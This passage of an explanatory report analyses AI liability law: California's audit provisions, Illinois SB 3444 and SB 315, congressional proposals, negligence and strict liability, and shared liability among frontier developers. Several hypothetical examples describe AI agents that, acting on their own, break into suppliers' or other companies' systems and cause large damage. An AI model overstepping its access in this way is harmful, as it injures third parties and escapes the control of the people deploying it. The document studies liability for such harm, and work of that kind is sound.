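This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys had wanted in 2025. A developer or deployer can tell the jury about its audit, and the jury can decide how much it matters. The clause is also neutral between the parties, so the audit would help the victim if the auditor had found a serious fault that the company ignored.

An audit may not reveal much about how safe a model is. The law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A version from two days earlier defined it as an assessment of whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and security. Under the final wording, an auditor might confirm that a fleet company has a procedure for recording software faults, even if nobody reads the records. A good lawyer could explain this limitation to a jury, but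 a customer choosing between two models might not know about it.

The law won't necessarily help customers compare models in other ways. Verification organizations must report each year on their methods, governance and changes in funding, but they don't have to publish their audit findings. The March 2025 bill would at least have required aggregated results. The enacted law leaves it to companies and their auditors to tell buyers how reliable each system is.

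The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed the final bill, said the law gives undefined standards significance in lawsuits and could turn voluntary audits into an expectation. Under the law, failing to follow a standard can't by itself create liability, but a victim's lawyer could still ask why a developer had skipped an audit that all its competitors had bought. If juries found the question persuasive, the risk of liability would give developers a reason to seek audits even without a shield.

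Auditors can still charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An August version had barred any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. The enacted text bars only operational and management dependence, though it requires the agency to consider whether financial relationships affect an auditor's judgment. An auditor that relies on one large client may therefore still hesitate to criticize it. But a favorable audit now has much less legal value than a certificate would have had under the March 2025 version, so a company has less reason to pay for one that isn't credible.

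The law's effects will take time to appear. It comes into force on January 1, 2027, but the agency has until January 1, 2028, to set out how organizations can apply and what qualifies them. In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and other trade groups called the existing AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in delaying new requirements, but California did lack agreed professional standards for such audits.

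### The fleet example in each version

The committee's example came out differently as the bill changed.

| Version | Claim against the fleet company | Claim against the developer | Does the company gain legally by not inspecting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Blocked unless its misconduct was intentional | Blocked unless its misconduct was intentional | Yes |
| May 2025 | Allowed | Allowed, but the family must overcome a presumption of care | No |
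| January 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | No |
| Law signed in September 2026 | Allowed, with any covered audit as evidence | Allowed, with any covered audit as evidence | No |

From May 2025 onward, the family would have had a strong negligence case against the fleet company, which had noticed serious faults and used the vehicles anyway. The case against the developer would have depended more on what the developer knew. If the fleet company had reported the faults and the developer had done nothing, the family could have used those reports to overcome the presumption.

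The May version had a possible loophole. It protected anyone who developed an AI model or application, so a company that built its own driving software and operated the vehicles might have claimed the presumption. In this example, the company could easily have lost the presumption, because its own records would show that it knew about the faults.

The January version did the most to bring the faults to a certifier's attention. Certifiers had to plan for both developers and deployers to disclose the risks they detected, and had to monitor models after certification. If the fleet company had taken part, the certifier might have learned of the problem before anyone died. But certification was voluntary and no longer carried legal protection, so the company might not have taken part.

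The last column also holds only if the family can find the evidence and afford to sue. As Shavell's model shows, ordinary negligence law gives a deployer little reason to inspect when victims seldom sue or the company can't pay.

### Possible repairs to the shield

A legislature that still wanted to reward certification could limit the protection to developers, as the May version did. It could also remove the protection from any deployer that knew of a serious fault and failed to act. That exception would also have to cover faults that a reasonable inspection would have found. Otherwise, it would make the committee's problem worse, because a deployer could keep its protection by staying ignorant.

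A law could also reduce damages for users of certified models instead of eliminating them, as Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest for many activities. In the example of the fleet company, halving the damages would reduce the expected cost of skipping the inspection from $1 million to $500,000. The company would still inspect, because that costs $450,000 on average. If the law reduced damages by 60%, skipping the inspection would cost only $400,000, and the company would stop inspecting. A legislature would therefore need a good estimate of inspection and repair costs, which would differ from one company to another.

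Certifiers could also be made liable for careless work. In their letter about AB 1405, the trade groups wanted auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. Liability would give injured people someone else to sue and certifiers a reason to resist pressure from clients, but certifiers would need enough money or insurance to pay damages. After Dodd-Frank made rating agencies easier to sue, the agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings in official bond documents. AI certifiers might likewise refuse to certify risky models.

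Protection could instead weaken as the harm grows. For example, a certificate might shield a developer from liability for the first $10 million of harm caused by a fault, half of the next $90 million, and nothing above $100 million. A fault that caused $200 million of harm would then cost the developer up to $145 million. The developer would be protected from liability for small harms but would still have a strong reason to guard against disasters, which a certifier may never have tested for.

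This design would not solve the problem in the committee's example if the fleet company had the same protection, because a single death would probably fall within the first $10 million. The developer's liability also depends on how a court measures the harm. Suppose a faulty model destroys $5,000 worth of property for each of 20,000 people. The developer owes nothing if the court considers each claim separately, but owes $45 million if the court adds up all the harm from the fault, which comes to $100 million. Only adding up the harm gives the developer much reason to prevent a failure that affects many users at once, but the first victims may reach court before anyone knows the total.

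A small developer might not be able to pay in either case. If it has $5 million in assets, owing $145 million would deter it no more than owing $5 million. For such companies, the shield would remove liability for the smaller harms they could pay for and leave them liable only for harms far too large for them to pay for. Requiring them to carry insurance would help if they could find an insurer willing to cover the largest losses.

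## The Illinois catastrophe shield and the debate in Congress

In 2026 Illinois considered Senate Bill 3444, which would have protected developers of frontier models from liability only when the harm was enormous. A shield that weakens as the harm grows would do the opposite, leaving developers exposed to liability for disasters. Developers could have qualified for the Illinois protection by publishing documents about their own safety work. The bill stalled in May, and several of the proposals now before Congress would make developers easier to sue.

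### What SB 3444 would have protected

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" that its frontier model caused or materially enabled. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that happens in one of two ways. Either someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model does something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield would therefore cover harm on this scale from an AI agent that hacked a power grid, but not from a medical model that missed thousands of tumors.

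A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. A smaller developer whose model fell below both limits would remain liable for the same disaster.

The developer would lose the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would also have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report at release summarizing its test results. It could redact trade secrets, other proprietary information and details that might compromise the model's security.

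Nobody outside the company would have to check any of this. The protocol must state "whether and how" the developer will use third parties to assess risk, so a developer could comply by saying it won't use any. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The federal route would bring in outside experts, but the developer could qualify without their finding the model safe.

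The bill required the developer to follow its protocol only before release. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor a model it deployed itself, but a developer that stopped monitoring a month after release would apparently have kept its protection. Ohio's data-breach defense is stricter because it requires a company to keep following its security program.

### The incentive to prevent a $1 billion accident

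Suppose a developer's agent has a 2% chance this year of breaking into other companies' systems and doing $1 billion of damage. A $5 million safeguard would cut that chance to 1%, preventing $10 million of damage on average. A court would probably find the developer negligent for leaving it out. If victims won 60% of the time, the developer would expect to pay $12 million without the safeguard and nothing with it, so it would buy the safeguard.

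Under SB 3444, the developer would expect to pay no damages with or without the safeguard, as long as no court found it reckless. It would still buy the safeguard if an accident would cost the company itself more than $500 million, for example in lost customers. A large developer could lose that much, since CrowdStrike's shares lost a quarter of their value after its outage. But a developer that expected an accident to cost it only $300 million would save money by leaving out the safeguard, even though the benefit to society would be twice what the safeguard costs.

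The exception for recklessness restores some of the incentive, because a court might call it reckless to ignore a known 2% chance of a $1 billion accident. But the developer would be legally safer if it had never estimated the chance, like the fleet company that avoided inspecting its vehicles under California's March 2025 bill. SB 3444 required developers to describe and carry out their testing, but they could choose how demanding the tests were.

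The $1 billion threshold would also give developers a reason not to contain accidents. Suppose a developer could limit how many computers its agent can reach, so that an accident would do $600 million of damage instead of $1.5 billion. The developer would be immune without the limit, but with it could owe $600 million if a court found the developer careless in some other way.

The bill could also discourage human oversight. When an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, the shield applies only if the agent acted without meaningful human intervention. A developer whose agent waited for a person's approval might therefore lose protection that the developer of a fully autonomous agent would have.

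Supporters could fairly reply that liability does little to prevent a disaster costing trillions of dollars, because a company can't lose more than it owns. That argument is weaker for a $1 billion accident, which the largest developers could pay for. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in its copyright settlement. A better reason to expect the shield to have a limited effect is that Illinois can't easily protect a developer from suits under other states' laws, and a disaster this large would probably harm people in many states.

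### The bill's defeat and the audit law

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified in favor of SB 3444 and argued for a federal framework instead of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). That argument supports uniform reporting rules better than it supports the shield, because immunity in one state would make liability less uniform. OpenAI later emphasized transparency and penalties for noncompliance like those in California and New York.

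Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). It backed SB 3261 instead, which would have required public safety plans and made developers liable for some serious harms to children. The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI.

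The bill's sponsor, Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham, wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, according to PPC Land (2026). An advocacy group, the Secure AI project, reported that 90% of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as the group described it, left out the bill's conditions, which might have persuaded some respondents to support an exemption. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record of *SB3444* (2026).

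The legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, that same month, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Unlike SB 3444, SB 315 requires independent audits, which large frontier developers must have every year starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill before it passed. Legislatures may therefore not need to offer immunity to win large developers' support for outside audits, although companies sometimes endorse a bill to avoid a stricter one.

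SB 315 doesn't give individuals a right to sue over harm from AI, according to the Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*. Victims have to rely on other law, such as negligence, where an audit might be evidence of how careful the developer was.

### What deployers would face

SB 3444 would have protected developers but not their customers. Suppose a delivery company with $20 million in assets uses an AI agent to manage its accounts with suppliers, and the agent breaks into the suppliers' systems and does $1.2 billion of damage. If the developer is immune, the suppliers will sue the delivery company. To recover anything, they must show that the company was careless, perhaps because it gave the agent passwords the agent didn't need. Even if they succeed, they will bankrupt the company and recover less than 2% of their losses.

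The delivery company probably couldn't make the developer share the cost. The shield would likely block such a claim, and developers' standard contracts already limit what they owe customers. A large bank might negotiate a better contract, but a small company would have to accept the risk or do without the agent.

Liability would give the delivery company a reason to supervise the agent. But the company can't repair the model, and a company with $20 million has little reason to care whether an accident causes $20 million in damage or $1.2 billion.

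Other bills would hold the deployer responsible for what it controls. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the product or intentionally misused it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a summary of a 2025 federal bill, describes a similar rule. Neither test covers a deployer that uses an unmodified agent as intended but never supervises it, so the duty to supervise would have to come from ordinary negligence law.

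### Liability proposals in Congress

The Trump administration has publicly rejected a liability shield for frontier developers. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged a House committee not to give them a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He repeated the point on television the following week (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

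Bessent's description was too broad for at least one of the companies, Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked on voluntary standards. Such a waiver is much less than immunity for injuries. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 fits Bessent's description better.

Refusing a waiver helps victims only where they already have a claim. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being legally responsible. Courts also have few precedents for dividing responsibility between the developer and the user (Eastland,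 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

Several proposals would fill part of this gap. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Hawley's call for new regulation conflicts with the position of the White House and much of the Republican Party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

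Democratic representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from AI agents and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Another draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Neither draft had become law by early December.

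The RISE Act would do the opposite by protecting developers whose products professionals use, but Congress could also limit liability less directly. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate leaders were negotiating a bill in September, but had not published its text. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would override state AI laws. Its effect on liability depends largely on whether it would override only state AI regulations or also injury claims under state law.

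The wording matters because in *Riegel* the Supreme Court read a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices to cover lawsuits too. If Congress banned state "requirements" for AI without explicitly preserving injury claims, developers could make the same argument. Congress can override state AI rules and still let victims sue. Another 2026 Senate draft would do both, giving people harmed by AI systems claims against developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

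### Letting courts develop negligence law

If Congress does nothing, courts will decide most of these cases under negligence law. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) gives a qualified defense of that approach. Negligence law covers harm from a developer's internal use of a model, a stolen model, and a model the developer gives away. Product liability law often depends on a commercial sale, so it may not cover these cases, and courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product.

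Negligence law can also take account of benefits that the developer doesn't receive. Suppose a developer could release a model that finds flaws in software. Companies would use it to prevent $2 billion of losses, criminals would use it to do $300 million of damage, and the developer would earn $100 million. Society would gain from the release, but a developer that had to pay for all the damage wouldn't release the model. Under negligence law, it could release the model if it took reasonable precautions and expected courts to agree that the benefits justified the remaining risk.

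Ramakrishnan identifies two weaknesses in current negligence law and proposes changes that courts could make themselves. First, developers usually have no duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm. If a carelessly designed sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan would require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things the law would treat as crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

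The second weakness is that carelessness is hard to prove. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer it from a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide, without further evidence about how the developer built the chatbot. This partly answers the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence. But the developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful. Courts also change the law one case at a time, usually after someone has been hurt, while AI models change every few months.

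Ramakrishnan raises the most serious objection, which is that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because what they find may help victims sue them. Society depends heavily on these developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan doesn't think any change to the liability rules can adequately solve this problem, and concludes that regulators or neutral experts must have the power to ensure that developers investigate.

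A legislature could also protect disclosure without protecting the developer from liability for the harm. For example, it could bar victims from using an incident report that the developer filed promptly as evidence of carelessness, but let them sue using other evidence. That would resemble the narrow protection that could help medical device makers when they fix their software.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

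The Future of Life Institute proposes nearly the reverse of SB 3444. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect.

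In the earlier example, the developer would expect to pay $20 million without the $5 million safeguard and $10 million with it, so it would buy the safeguard. Avoiding tests would not help it, because it would owe the same amount whether or not it knew about the fault. It might still keep bad results secret to protect its reputation or to make it harder for victims to prove that its model caused the harm.

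The threshold would also encourage developers to contain accidents, since smaller ones would fall under more lenient rules. Harm counts toward the threshold whether it comes from one event or builds up over any 12-month period. If a fault in a widely used model cost 200,000 people $5,000 each within a year, the total would reach $1 billion and strict liability would apply, even though each loss was small. This would give developers a reason to prevent correlated failures.

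One objection is that developers would withhold useful models, such as the example model that finds software flaws. The bill's high threshold makes this less of a problem. The example model would do only $300 million of damage, so the bill would not apply unless the model caused deaths, injuries or disruption above the other limits. The objection is stronger against Trahan's draft if that draft applies to smaller harms.

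Another objection is that deployers might check too little, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model, because the bill exempts them from strict liability and voids contracts that make them cover the developer's liability. But the bill preserves existing negligence claims, so a deployer that ignored obvious warnings could still have to pay damages.

The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers smaller harms and includes deployers. Under the bill, a victim of a defective model could collect the full damages from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. Whoever paid could then seek a share from the others. This would help a victim when the deployer was nearly bankrupt, but a wealthy deployer might have to pay first for a fault that was mostly the developer's.

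The companion bill also rejects the basic idea of a safe harbor, because complying with a regulation, voluntary standard or industry practice would not by itself defeat liability. Courts would consider how well the developer had tested its model. If the developer failed to produce the required records, the court could infer that those records would have hurt the developer's case. Skipping tests would therefore be a poor way to avoid liability, though a developer could still choose tests that were unlikely to find anything damaging.

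### Making frontier developers share the cost

Strict liability still can't make a company pay more than it has. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a disaster costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. State insurance funds work similarly when an insurer fails. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue.

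If a model causes $30 billion of harm and its developer has $10 billion, the other developers would pay the remaining $20 billion. The table assumes that victims win every claim the law allows and that the other developers can pay.

| Liability rule | Victims collect if the developer was careful | Victims collect if it was careless but not reckless |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444, for a covered harm | $0 | $0 |
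| Negligence | $0 | $10 billion |
| Strict liability | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Negligence with shared residual liability | $0 | $30 billion |
| Strict liability with shared residual liability | $30 billion | $30 billion |

A rival responsible for 40% of the shared cost would pay $8 billion. If the accident had a 1% chance of happening each year and the rival was sure to be charged, its expected payment would be $80 million a year for harm caused by another developer's model. The rival would therefore have a strong reason to press that developer for better safeguards, or to give away a tool that made everyone's models safer. Friedman thinks this could also weaken the pressure on developers to neglect safety to stay ahead.

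The obvious objection is moral hazard, since developers might take more risks if their rivals paid for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is to make the developer responsible for the damage exhaust its own resources first. In the example, it would lose its full $10 billion either way, so sharing the rest would not make it less careful. But bankrupting a developer could interrupt valuable safety work or let a less responsible company buy its technology. Friedman therefore considers letting the other developers pay sooner, perhaps as a loan to be repaid.

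A formula based on computing power and revenue would measure a company's size better than its care. A large developer with excellent safeguards might owe more than a small, reckless one, and improving those safeguards would not lower its share much. Rivals would also need access to each other's internal information to judge the danger, which could expose trade secrets or help them coordinate against new competitors. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption for safety agreements, but a broad one would make that coordination easier.

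Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. American law requires nuclear companies to contribute to a shared insurance pool that pays when a plant's own insurance runs out. Insurance pools paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, according to PPC Land. Weil notes, however, that scientists know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents but do not yet agree on equivalent rules for AI. AI developers that share a training method or a safety tool could also miss the same fault, so several might need money from a shared pool at once.
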